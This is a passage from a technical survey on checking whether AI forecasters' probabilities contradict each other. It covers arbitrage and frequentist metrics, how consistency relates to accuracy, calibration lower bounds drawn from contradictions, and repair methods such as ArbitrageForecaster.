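This is the difference between two logarithmic scores, so the trader earns money on a question only if the new price is a better forecast than the old one. If both sides are priced at 60%, the trader sells both tickets until each price falls to 50%. Exactly one of the two events must happen. The trader loses $\ln 0.6 - \ln 0.5 = 0.182$ on that one and gains $\ln 0.5 - \ln 0.4 = 0.223$ on the other. The profit is 0.041 whichever event happens, or about four cents if the market's unit is a dollar.

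For any pair of forecasts, let the forecaster give $a$ to the event and $b$ to its opposite, and let the trader move the prices to $p$ and $1-p$. The total profit is

$$2\ln p - \ln\big[a(1-b)\big] \ \text{ if the event happens}, \qquad 2\ln(1-p) - \ln\big[(1-a)b\big] \ \text{ if it does not}$$

Raising $p$ increases the first amount and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is highest when they are equal. This happens at

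$$p = \frac{\sqrt{a(1-b)}}{\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)b}}$$

and substituting this $p$ into either expression gives the arbitrage metric for negation:

$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)b}\right)$$

| Event | Opposite | Sum of the two roots | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 51% | 0.99995 | 0.0001 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.995 | 0.010 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.980 | 0.041 |
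| 89% | 1% | 0.972 | 0.057 |

Doubling the excess from 10 points to 20 roughly quadruples the profit, so small inconsistencies barely affect the metric. The last row has the same 10-point gap as 50% and 60%, but yields almost six times the profit because the two forecasts imply very different odds. Giving the opposite 1% implies odds of 99 to 1 for the event, while 89% implies odds of about 8 to 1. Fluri and colleagues' negation score would have treated both pairs of forecasts as equally bad.

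The same idea works for every check. If the forecaster gives probabilities $f_1, \dots, f_n$, the trader chooses prices $p_1, \dots, p_n$ to make the worst case as good as possible:

$$V = \max_{p_1,\dots,p_n} \ \min_{\omega} \ \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i(\omega)$$

Here $\omega$ runs over the combinations of outcomes that logic allows, and $g_i$ is the trader's gain on question $i$, from the formula at the start. If a conditional question's condition isn't met, the bet is void and the gain is zero. The team derived exact formulas for three checks and used a numerical method for the rest. They counted a set as a failure if the guaranteed profit was at least 0.01, about the profit that forecasts of 50% and 60% yield.

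Profits on different checks are in the same unit, so the team can average them. But the checks aren't perfectly comparable, because some have two questions and others four, and an extra question can only give the trader more chances to profit.

### The frequentist metric

For their second metric, Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster who simulates the future $n$ times and reports how often an event occurs. This forecaster has no systematic faults, but its reports vary by chance. If the event's true probability is $t$, the variance of the report is $t(1-t)/n$. The metric measures how large a contradiction is compared with the variation that such a forecaster would show. For negation, it is

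$$v = \frac{|a + b - 1|}{\sqrt{a(1-a) + b(1-b) + 0.001}}$$

The 0.001 prevents division by zero when the forecaster is certain. A set fails if $v$ is above 0.129, a value that a forecaster with 400 simulations would exceed by chance about 1% of the time. Forecasts of 50% and 59% score 0.128 and just pass, while 50% and 60% score 0.143 and fail. The pair 89% and 1% scores 0.30, so this metric also penalizes a gap more heavily near certainty.

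Both metrics rise gradually from zero, which separates slips from serious contradictions. A yes-or-no test of coherence would be almost useless because nearly every real forecaster would fail it, as would a model that gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next. The team chose the figure of 400 simulations, and it doesn't measure how noisy any particular model is. If a model's answers vary more from run to run than that figure implies, some of its failures will still be noise.

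### Do consistent forecasters predict better?

The table gives the correlation, across forecasters, between violations on each check and the Brier score. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together in a perfect straight line, so forecasters with worse violations were always less accurate. Zero would mean no linear relation.

| Check | Arbitrage, market questions | Arbitrage, news questions | Frequentist, market questions | Frequentist, news questions |
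|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | **0.92** | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Double conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
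| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The two conditional checks did well on both sets of questions and with both metrics, and Paleka and colleagues suggest that the conditional check could stand in for accuracy when outcomes are unknown. Negation, the simplest and most familiar check, was moderately useful on the market questions. Its correlation was negative on the news questions, where forecasters that failed the check more badly were, if anything, slightly more accurate. For some checks, the result also depends heavily on the metric. On the market questions, the correlation for expected evidence is 0.20 under one metric and 0.77 under the other.

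These correlations come from very few forecasters. The team's plots show 14 for the market questions and 12 for the news questions, and several of these are the same model with a different prompt. Even if all 12 were independent, the standard 95% confidence interval around the combined correlation of 0.49 would run from about −0.1 to 0.8. The interval around 0.92 is roughly 0.76 to 0.97, but 0.92 is the highest of 40 correlations, and the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. On the news questions, the same check and metric gave 0.71.

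General ability may also explain part of the relation. A stronger model is likely to be better at both logic and forecasting, so the two measures would rise together even if consistency added no information about accuracy beyond general ability. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge this and compare the consistency scores with results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. The models' error rates on its college-level questions correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 on the market questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The combined consistency scores had higher correlations, but the advantage was small with the arbitrage metric, which gave 0.62 and 0.49. A cleaner test would compare forecasters with similar exam scores, but a dozen forecasters are too few for that.

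The team also dropped every forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25, such as the smallest Llama model when it answered without reasoning, because they thought including such forecasters would unfairly inflate the correlation. But applying this filter requires known outcomes. Someone who relies on consistency because there are no outcomes can't use it, and has no evidence from this study about how well the checks rank forecasters that are worse than chance.

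Even a perfect correlation across forecasters would apply only to their averages. It could help someone choose between two models, but it wouldn't show that a particular set of consistent forecasts is accurate.

### The forecaster that always says 50%

A forecaster that answers 50% to everything uses no information about the questions and always has a Brier score of 0.25. Paleka and colleagues point out that it passes the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks. It passes negation because its two answers add up to 100%, and expected evidence because any weighted average of 50% and 50% is 50%. By the rules in the table of checks, it also passes consequence, "and", "or" and "and-or".

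It fails the conditional check, because 50% × 50% is 25% and it gives 50% to both events happening. The team's formula for this check is the negation formula with $f(A) \times f(B \text{ given } A)$ in place of $a$, and with $1 - f(A \text{ and } B)$ in place of $b$. The guaranteed profit is therefore

$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.5} + \sqrt{0.75 \times 0.5}\right) \approx 0.069$$

which is almost seven times the threshold for failure. It fails the double conditional check by more, since 12.5% is further from 50%. It also fails the "but" check, where 50% should equal 50% plus 50%.

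The next table compares this forecaster with o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models available to the team in 2024. The o1-mini results are now mostly of historical interest. They come from the market questions, while the constant forecaster's figures follow from the definition of the metric.

| Check | o1-mini, average profit | o1-mini, sets failed | Always 50%, profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.07 | 58% | 0 |
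| Paraphrase | 0.07 | 56% | 0 |
| Consequence | 0.03 | 27% | 0 |
| And-or | 0.09 | 65% | 0 |
| And | 0.02 | 24% | 0 |
| Or | 0.11 | 48% | 0 |
| But | 0.11 | 60% | 0.170 |
| Conditional | 0.04 | 41% | 0.069 |
| Double conditional | 0.03 | 30% | 0.185 |
| Expected evidence | 0.04 | 47% | 0 |
| Average | 0.06 | 46% | 0.042 |

The constant forecaster has the better average and fails 30% of sets, compared with 46% for o1-mini. Yet o1-mini was more accurate, since its Brier score was good enough to keep it in the analysis. Adding the constant forecaster to the plots would have weakened the correlation.

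A forecaster that knows nothing about the events could pass all ten checks with a little arithmetic, although Paleka and colleagues expect that passing many different checks is hard without a consistent model of the world. It would give 50% to every base question and its negation, treat separate events as independent, and calculate the rest: 25% for "A and B", 75% for "A or B", and 50% for "B given A". These numbers satisfy every rule in the table. A tester would need sets of questions with more structure to catch this forecaster, such as one question for each of five candidates for the same office, where five answers of 50% add up to 250%.

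A real model is unlikely to behave this way by accident, but training that rewarded only consistency could push it in this direction. The team's system for removing contradictions, ArbitrageForecaster, became more consistent on the checks it targeted but not reliably more accurate.

### Newer models on similar checks

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) ran the ten checks on one model before and after training it to forecast better. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 52,000 questions drawn from the news and rewarded it for accurate forecasts and for confidence that matched its accuracy. The trained model was more accurate and better calibrated on later events, but its average arbitrage violation fell only from 0.031 to 0.026, and its average frequentist violation from 0.172 to 0.165. The paper's main text reports improvements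 of 44% and 19%, but its check-by-check results show 15% and 4%.

Scores on the conditional check, which had best predicted accuracy across models, improved here by just 15% on the arbitrage metric and 2% on the frequentist one. Scores on the double conditional check hardly changed, and those on the negation check got 46% worse on the arbitrage metric. So most of the contradictions remained despite a large gain in forecasting skill. The comparison isn't perfect, because Chandak and colleagues measured consistency on the yes-or-no questions that resolve by 2028, and accuracy mainly on open-ended questions about the summer of 2025. Still, it is some evidence that the correlation across models reflects general differences between them, and that improving accuracy doesn't necessarily improve consistency.

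Contradictions also persist in stronger systems. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 with access to news searches on questions from May to July 2026. Its Brier score was 0.152, much better than chance. But when it forecast an event and its opposite separately, the squared gap between the sum of the two probabilities and 100% was 0.047, equivalent to a gap of about 22 percentage points. Squaring gives extra weight to large gaps, so a minority of very inconsistent pairs may account for much of this. The questions and metric differ from those used for o1-mini, so the two results don't show whether models have improved.

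*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports much better results, with excellent scores for most models on two checks, one for outcomes that exclude each other and one for outcomes that imply each other. Both checks compared the possible outcomes of a single event, whereas Paleka and colleagues asked about each event in isolation. That may explain part of the difference, given how much GPT-OSS-120B improved when it saw all its questions together.

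### A second correlation, on stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar found an even closer relation between consistency and accuracy in 15 recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. They divided a stock's possible returns on the next trading day into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that the ranges can form, such as "the return falls in the first or third range". They then calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee.

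Their measure is linear and caps the trader's total bets at one dollar, so its values aren't comparable with the logarithmic ones above. It equals the largest change to any single probability in the repair that keeps that largest change as small as possible. For a forecaster who gives 60% to both an event and its opposite, the profit is 0.10, because that repair lowers both forecasts by ten points.

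GPT-OSS-120B was the most consistent model, with an average profit of 0.002, and Mistral Small 3.2 was the least, with 0.199. The Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, but they put the models in a very similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Consistency separated the models more clearly, since the difference in profit was statistically distinguishable from zero for 101 of the 105 pairs of models, compared with 32 pairs for the Brier score. Leakage may have affected the accuracy results, because several models have knowledge cutoffs after the dates in the test. The consistency scores don't use the outcomes, though a model that had memorized the outcomes would look perfectly coherent.

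This set of events is also harder for a know-nothing forecaster to pass. One that always says 50% would give the four ranges a total of 200%. A trader could guarantee a profit of 0.25 against it, more than against any of the 15 models, and its Brier score of 0.25 would also be the worst. But a forecaster that gives 25% to each range and adds these up correctly would be coherent. Its Brier score over the 14 events would be 3/14, or about 0.214, whichever range occurs, so it would rank first for consistency and near the bottom for accuracy without using any stock prices. The high correlation was found among the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, and it need not hold for other kinds of forecaster.

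Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, found an exception to this pattern in a pair of real systems, where the less consistent one was more accurate. They built 1,000 small artificial worlds in which the exact probability of every event can be calculated, which removes the noise that comes from scoring against single outcomes. Kev, a four-billion-parameter model adapted to assign probabilities to a list of options, was closer on average to the exact probabilities than Jev, a hosted decision service. Yet Kev's probabilities for an event and its opposite, which should add up to 100%, missed that total by an average of 51 percentage points, compared with 9 for Jev. Chen and Li measured accuracy on requests for a full list of categories, but measured consistency on separate questions about an event and its opposite. Kev could be fairly accurate on the first kind of request and badly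 wrong on the second, so testers who want to infer accuracy from consistency should at least run the checks on the kind of question whose answers will be used.

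## How much error contradictions alone can prove

The correlation between consistency and accuracy has exceptions, as Kev and Jev showed. Logic supports a weaker conclusion that has no exceptions. A tester can calculate the least error that a set of contradictory probabilities must contain, whatever the truth turns out to be.

### One test for every contradiction

Each of the ten checks in Paleka and colleagues' benchmark covers only a few questions at a time, so a forecaster could pass them all while giving each of five candidates for one office a 50% chance.

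*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes a test that catches every contradiction of this kind. The tester searches for the best possible Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone who accepts them at the stated probabilities. De Finetti's theorem shows that probabilities for a finite set of events are coherent exactly when no Dutch book can be made against them. If the search finds none, no other consistency check on the same answers can find a contradiction.

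A computer can find the best Dutch book by solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem. The tester lists every outcome $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_m$ that logic allows. Let $p_i$ be the stated probability of event $E_i$, and let $b_i$ be the number of one-dollar tickets on it that a trader buys, with a negative number for tickets sold. The largest sure loss is

$$L(p) = \max_{b} \ \min_{j} \ \sum_{i} b_i\,\big(\mathbf{1}[E_i \text{ happens in } \omega_j] - p_i\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i |b_i| \le 1$$

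The minimum picks the trader's worst outcome, and the limit on total bets keeps the profit finite. For a forecaster who gives 60% to an event and 60% to its opposite, the trader's profit is

$$0.4b_1 - 0.6b_2 \ \text{ if the event happens}, \qquad -0.6b_1 + 0.4b_2 \ \text{ if it does not}$$

The average of these two amounts is $-0.1(b_1 + b_2)$, which is at most 0.1 because the bets total at most 1. The smaller amount can't exceed the average, so it is also at most 0.1. Selling half a ticket on each event earns 0.1 either way, so the largest sure loss is 0.1 per unit staked. This is the 20-cent loss from the original Dutch book divided by its two tickets.

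Andrews and Sarkar give a real example with three events. A model gave a 40% probability that a stock's return would fall in one range, 38.33% that it would fall in the next range, and 81.67% that it would fall in either. The first two probabilities add up to 78.33%, so the gap is 3.33 percentage points. A trader who buys a third of a ticket on each of the two ranges and sells a third of a ticket on the combined range earns a third of that gap, or 0.011, whatever the stock does.

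A forecaster can also contradict itself over time. Suppose it gives a candidate a 50% chance today and an upcoming debate equal chances of going well or badly. If it would give the candidate 80% after a good debate and 40% after a bad one, its expected future forecast is 60%, so its forecast today should also be 60%. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the current forecast and the expected future one differ by $D$, the most a trader can be guaranteed to take is a share $D/(1+D)$ of the forecaster's wealth. Here $D$ is 0.1, so the share is about 9%. The paper notes that such a loss doesn't show that either forecast is inaccurate.

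### What a pass leaves open

A sure loss of zero means that some probability distribution fits the answers, but as Andrews says, that distribution could be arbitrary. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster is coherent on any set of questions. A tester can conclude from a pass only that the answers have not been refuted.

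A pass also covers only the questions asked, and adding a question can raise the sure loss but never lower it. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks separately, then added 16 questions about both together, such as whether both returns would fall in given ranges. The average sure loss rose by 0.0024, more than the model's average of 0.0021 on their standard one-stock test.

Andrews applies the same reasoning to a model's preferences. The model repeatedly chooses what to buy with a fixed budget as prices change. A theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat gives the exact conditions under which some consistent set of preferences could explain all the choices. In an experiment that Andrews describes, GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 out of 1 on a test of this kind, better than human subjects. But a model that consistently pursued a harmful goal could score just as well, so a high score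 is weak evidence that a model's preferences are good.

The linear program also depends on the tester's list of possible outcomes. If the list leaves out a real possibility, a good forecaster can fail. For example, if a tester lists sport, business and politics as the only possible topics of a news story, a forecaster who gives them a total of 80% looks incoherent, though it may be right to leave 20% for science. Including impossible outcomes is safer, since it can only hide contradictions. In mathematics, testers often can't avoid including them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that anyone who gives less than 100% to a logical truth is open to a sure loss, even if they can't know it is true. A mathematician who gives an unproved theorem 50% is therefore incoherent in the strict sense. But a tester who also doesn't know whether the theorem is true has to list both possibilities,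 and will find nothing wrong.

### The least miscalibration that fits the answers

The sure loss is a betting profit, and its implications for accuracy aren't obvious. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, connects contradictions to calibration by considering every pattern of true outcomes that logic allows, calculating how badly calibrated the model would be under each, and taking the smallest value. The model's real calibration error can't be lower than this value, and Kato calls such a lower bound a certificate.

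Average probabilities are sometimes enough to prove error. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, gave Jev 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies, and asked about each label separately. Jev's probabilities averaged 38%, but they should have averaged 33.3% because one label in three is correct. We can therefore tell that Jev overstated the probabilities by almost five points on average without knowing which labels are correct.

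Averages can also hide errors. Kato's main example uses an event and its opposite, such as a rainy day and a dry day. The days are divided into four equal groups.

| Group | Stated chance of rain | Stated chance of a dry day | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 150% |
| 3 | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 100% | 25% | 125% |

Averaged over all days, the forecaster gives rain a 50% chance and a dry day a 50% chance. These add up to 100%, so the averages don't prove any error.

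But calibration normally means more than correct averages. Of all the days on which the forecaster gives a 75% chance of a dry day, 75% should be dry. The forecaster's error is smallest if it rains on every day with a 100% rain forecast and on no day with a 0% rain forecast. All the rain forecasts are then right, and so are the 50% dry-day forecasts, because half the days in groups 1 and 2 are dry. But group 3 is always dry when the forecaster said 75%, and group 4 is never dry when it said 25%. Those forecasts are each off by 25 points and make up half of the dry-day forecasts, so the average error is 12.5 points on the dry-day question and zero on the rain question. Across both questions, it is 6.25 points, or 1/16.

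No other weather gives a smaller error. If it rained on a share $x$ of the days in group 3, the dry-day forecasts would be off by $|x - 1/4|$, but the 0% rain forecasts would be off by an extra $x$ on those days. The two errors add up to at least 1/4 for any $x$, and the same argument applies to group 4.

A stricter standard combines the errors in both answers. On days when the forecaster says 0% for rain and 50% for a dry day, the forecasts add up to 50%, but the actual shares of those days that are rainy and dry add up to 100%, so the two errors total at least 50 percentage points. The minimum is also 50 points in group 2, and it is 25 in groups 3 and 4. These minimums average 37.5 points per pair, or 18.75 points (3/16) per answer.

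| Days that the tester groups together | Least possible average error |
|---|---|
| All days | 0 |
| Days with the same answer to one question | 1/16 |
| Days with the same answers to both questions | 3/16 |

An auditor who measured the average contradiction and reported 3/16 as the calibration error of the individual answers would claim three times as much error as the evidence proves.

Kato shows that each of these numbers is also a trader's guaranteed average profit. The trader who earns 1/16 must use only a ticket's own price to decide whether to buy or sell it. This trader profits in group 3 by buying both tickets for 75 cents and collecting a dollar, and in group 4 by selling both for $1.25 and paying out a dollar. To profit in the other two groups, the trader would have to buy the dry-day ticket in group 1 and sell it in group 2, but it costs 50 cents in both. A trader who can see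 both prices can tell the groups apart, so this trader profits in all four and earns 3/16 per ticket.

Li and colleagues' results show the difference between contradictions that cancel out and contradictions that don't. They asked Jev whether a label applied and, separately, whether it did not. The sum of the two probabilities differed from 100% by 6.4 points on average. For the open model Qwen3.8-27B, when it wrote out its probabilities, the average difference was 12.2 points. But when sums above and below 100% are allowed to offset each other, both systems' sums were too high by an average of 5.4 points. These averages therefore prove the same minimum error for both systems, 2.7 points per answer, although Qwen contradicted itself about twice as much.

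### Contradictory but calibrated, coherent but wrong

Groups 1 and 2 on their own describe a forecaster who contradicts itself every day and is still perfectly calibrated. It always knows whether it will rain, so when asked for the chance of rain it says 0% or 100%. When asked for the chance of a dry day, it ignores what it knows and gives the long-run frequency, 50%. The two answers should add up to 100% but always miss by 50 points, yet the answers to each question match the actual frequencies. Someone who asked only one of the questions would find the probabilities reliable. This may be why, as Kato observes, Jev's developer could call the model calibrated and also warn users not to expect separate answers to add up.

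Consistency checks can miss calibration errors entirely. For example, a forecaster might give a 30% chance of rain and a 70% chance of a dry day on half the days, and the reverse on the rest, when the true chance of rain is 50% whatever the forecast. The answers always add up to 100%, so all of Kato's lower bounds are zero, yet every forecast is 20 percentage points away from the true frequency. A forecaster who is always certain of rain in a place where it never rains is also coherent, and has the largest possible calibration error.

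Like other consistency checks, a positive certificate doesn't identify which answer is wrong. If a model gives 80% to an event and 80% to its opposite, the average error is at least 30 points, so at least one answer is off by 30 points or more. But the first answer might be exactly right and the second off by 60, or the other way round. Either answer alone would prove nothing, because events given an 80% chance might well happen 80% of the time. Kato proves more generally that answers to a single question can never be refuted in this way unless its event is certain or impossible, and that the model's answers to other questions can't put a minimum on the error of one chosen question. To get such a minimum, the tester has to assume something about the accuracy of the other answers.

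### Certificates for four real predictors

The exact bound is hard to use because tiny changes in the answers can make it jump. For example, the calibrated forecaster from groups 1 and 2 has a bound of zero. If its dry-day forecasts change from 50% to 49.9% in group 1 and 50.1% in group 2, each number appears in only one group, so the tester can no longer pool the two groups, and the bound rises to just over 1/4. Rounding to whole percentages brings it back to zero. Kato solves this problem by limiting how sharply the trader's bet may change with the price. Under one of the limits used in the study below, the bound for the unrounded forecasts is only 0.0005. The limited bound is never larger than the exact one, but it is positive whenever the exact one is, and it changes smoothly with the answers.

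Kato then tested four predictors: Jev; the open decision model Eikos-4B; Qwen3.5-4B, the language model Eikos is based on; and a text classifier built on DeBERTa. The predictors sorted news articles into 4 topics and encyclopedia entries into 14. For each text, they gave a probability for every topic in a multiple-choice question and answered separate questions, such as whether the text was about sport and whether it was not. Kato used 200 texts per data set to choose the settings, then registered the analysis publicly before collecting the main data.

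| Predictor | News, certified error | Encyclopedia, certified error |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.029 | not collected |
| Eikos-4B | 0.095 | 0.054 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.185 | 0.194 |
| DeBERTa | 0.070 | 0.032 |

All seven certificates were positive. For Qwen3.5-4B on news, for example, the weighted average calibration error across the questions was at least 18.5 points. Kato set the error rates so that all seven claims hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, provided the texts are independent draws from one source. The eighth pair, Jev on the encyclopedia entries, had a bound of zero in the pilot and didn't meet the registered condition for continuing, so the pilot had already removed the pair least likely to produce a positive result.

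Both data sets have correct labels, so Kato could also estimate the calibration errors directly. The certificates were between about half and nine-tenths of these estimates, so contradictions alone revealed much of these predictors' error. A simpler audit that used only average answers came within 0.009 of every certificate, so most of the provable error came from probabilities that were too high or too low overall. Predictors with coherent errors would have received much lower certificates. The certificates first became positive after between 170 and 1,580 texts, and many forecasting tests have fewer sets of questions than that.

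### Judges who disagree

A tester can also look for contradictions between two judges instead of between one model's answers. Suppose both answer the same yes-or-no questions and disagree on a share $d$ of them. Each time they disagree, exactly one is wrong. When they agree, either both are right or both are wrong. If both are wrong on a share $c$ of all the questions, their error rates add up to

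$$e_1 + e_2 = d + 2c \ \ge \ d$$

If the judges disagree on 30 questions out of 100, they have made at least 30 mistakes between them, so at least one of them is wrong on 15 or more questions. If they never disagree, $d$ is zero and each judge's error rate equals $c$, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. For example, two copies of one model could agree on every question and make all the same mistakes.

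*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this asymmetry to build alarms for AI judges. The user sets a minimum accuracy, and the alarm goes off if no possible answer key would let every judge reach it. The paper's example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which a judge reads two chatbots' answers and chooses A, B or a tie. One judge was the combined vote of the benchmark's creators, which was A 5 times, B 10 times and a tie 10 times. The other was GPT-4, which chose A 4 times, B 18 times and a tie 3 times.

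These totals can rule out some levels of accuracy. Suppose both graders were right on more than two-thirds of the true As, of the true Bs and of the true ties. GPT-4 chose A only 4 times, so there could be at most 5 true As. It called only 3 ties, so there could be at most 4 true ties. The creators chose B 10 times, so there could be at most 14 true Bs. Those limits add up to 23, but there were 25 comparisons, so at least one grader was right on no more than two-thirds of at least one label. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm would go off at any threshold above 46%, but the published totals don't support a figure that low. With 6 As, 15 Bs and 4 ties in the answer key, both graders could be right on at least two-thirds of each label.

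Agreement also proves little. In the published votes, the two graders gave the same verdict on 14 of the 25 comparisons, but a majority of other human experts disagreed with them on 5 of those 14. The majority may be wrong too. MT-Bench's human experts agree with each other about 80% of the time, so if each comparison has a correct answer, they are wrong at least 10% of the time on average. Corrada-Emmanuel proposes that researchers who build an answer key from experts' votes report what the disagreements imply about the experts' accuracy. But if there is no correct answer, as with some of the fuzzy tasks that Bowkis and colleagues describe, disagreement doesn't show that anyone made a mistake.

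Disagreement proves less when the judges give probabilities, because they may know different things. Suppose one forecaster always says 50%, while another says 30% half the time and 70% the other half. They disagree on every question, but both can be calibrated if the second has more information. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, work out when two forecasters cannot both be calibrated. In their example, one forecaster always gives an investment a 50% chance of doubling, while the other says 10% in half of the cases and 70% in the rest. The second forecaster's average is 40%, and the two averages can't both match the share of the same investments that double, so at least one forecaster is miscalibrated.

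A trader could profit from this by buying tickets at the second forecaster's prices and selling them at the first's. The trader gains 40 cents per ticket when the second forecaster says 10% and loses 20 cents when it says 70%, so the average gain is 10 cents, however the investments turn out. The forecasters' calibration errors must also add up to at least 10 points.

To correct either forecaster, someone has to decide which one to trust. If the first is calibrated, half of the investments double, and the smallest correction to the second raises its forecasts from 10% and 70% to 20% and 80%. This improves its Brier score by 0.01, whichever investments double. If the second is calibrated instead, the first should say 40%, and the same correction would make the second forecaster worse.

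Kong and colleagues applied the method to three language models with eight billion parameters each. They trusted each model's version from before instruction training, because such versions tend to be less accurate but better calibrated, and used its answers to correct the instruction-trained version. On common multiple-choice benchmarks, this reduced the instruction-trained versions' calibration error by more than 40% without an answer key.

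## Whether removing contradictions makes forecasts more accurate

A contradiction proves that at least one forecast is wrong, but removing it may not make the forecasts more accurate. In Paleka and colleagues' benchmark, more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, but this may be because stronger models are better at both. In that case, making a model more consistent could leave its accuracy unchanged.

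### A repair that is better in every outcome

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that for every incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set gets a better total score in every possible outcome. The theorem covers any finite list of events and any continuous, strictly proper scoring rule, provided the total is the sum of the scores for each event. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, describes a later extension to scores that aren't simple sums and proves that a condition weaker than continuity is enough.

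Take the forecaster who gives 60% to an event and 60% to its opposite. Changing both forecasts to 50% removes the contradiction. If the event happens, the squared errors are:

| Forecasts | Error on the event | Error on its opposite | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

If the event doesn't happen, the two error columns swap and the totals stay the same, so the repair improves the total by 0.02 either way.

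The proof is easiest to see as geometry. Plot the two forecasts as a point on a square. The coherent pairs form a diagonal line, and the two possible outcomes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are the ends of that line. The total squared error is the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome. Moving from (0.6, 0.6) to the nearest point on the line, (0.5, 0.5), brings the forecast closer to both ends. In general, if $f$ is the incoherent forecast, $g$ the nearest coherent one and $y$ the outcome, then

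$$\|y-g\|^2 \le \|y-f\|^2 - \|g-f\|^2$$

so the total error falls by at least the square of the distance moved. Here that is $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$. For other proper scores, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a more general measure that has the same property.

The guaranteed gain grows with the square of the contradiction's size, so removing a small contradiction improves the score very little. For example, if a model gives 55% to both an event and its opposite, correcting each forecast to 50% improves the total score by only 0.005.

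Not every coherent replacement is an improvement. If the original forecasts are 60% that an event will happen and 60% that it won't, only coherent pairs that give the event between about 49% and 51% have a lower total error whether or not it happens. Forecasts of 10% and 90% are also coherent, but their total error would be 1.62 if the event happened. If the original forecasts are coherent, no other set has a lower error in every outcome, however inaccurate the originals are.

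The guarantee also applies only to the total error. In the table, the error on the event itself rises from 0.16 to 0.25, so anyone who cared only about that question would be worse off. If the event's true probability was 60%, keeping the first forecast and lowering the second to 40% would have been a better repair, with an expected total error of 0.48 rather than 0.50. But you can't tell from the two forecasts alone which one to keep.

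In an election example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. This is impossible because any win by at least five points is also a win by at least one. The nearest coherent forecasts are 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, this change improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, it brings the two forecasts closer to the truth overall but makes the first one worse, since that forecast was exactly right.

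### ArbitrageForecaster

Paleka and colleagues built a system called ArbitrageForecaster that makes such repairs automatically. It takes the prices that the trader in their arbitrage metric would choose, which are coherent, and uses them as corrected forecasts. The trader's profit is then the guaranteed improvement in the total logarithmic score. The system works in three steps:

1. It generates questions that are logically related to the original one, such as its opposite.
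2. It asks the base model for a separate forecast on each.
3. It calculates the trader's prices and returns the one for the original question.

The repaired probabilities depend on the scoring rule. If a model gives 89% to an event and 1% to its opposite, using squared error changes these to 94% and 6%, while the trader's prices are about 97% and 3%.

Forecasts corrected in this way can still contradict each other, because the system corrects each question using a different set of related questions. Suppose a model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it, and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. For the original question, the system combines 50% and 60% and returns about 55%. For the first paraphrase, it combines 60% and 70% and returns about 65%, so the two forecasts are still ten points apart. To shrink this gap, the team ran the procedure again on its own output. They proved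 that if the forecasts settle at values strictly between 0% and 100% as the rounds continue, the consistency violations approach zero.

Applying all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question, and the team estimated that four nested rounds would cost about $2,500 per question even with the cheap model GPT-4o-mini, so they tried only three checks. The table shows the average arbitrage violation on news questions after four rounds, or after four successive corrections for expected evidence. Lower is better.

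| Checks used for the correction | Negation | Paraphrase | Expected evidence | Conditional | All ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
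| Expected evidence | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

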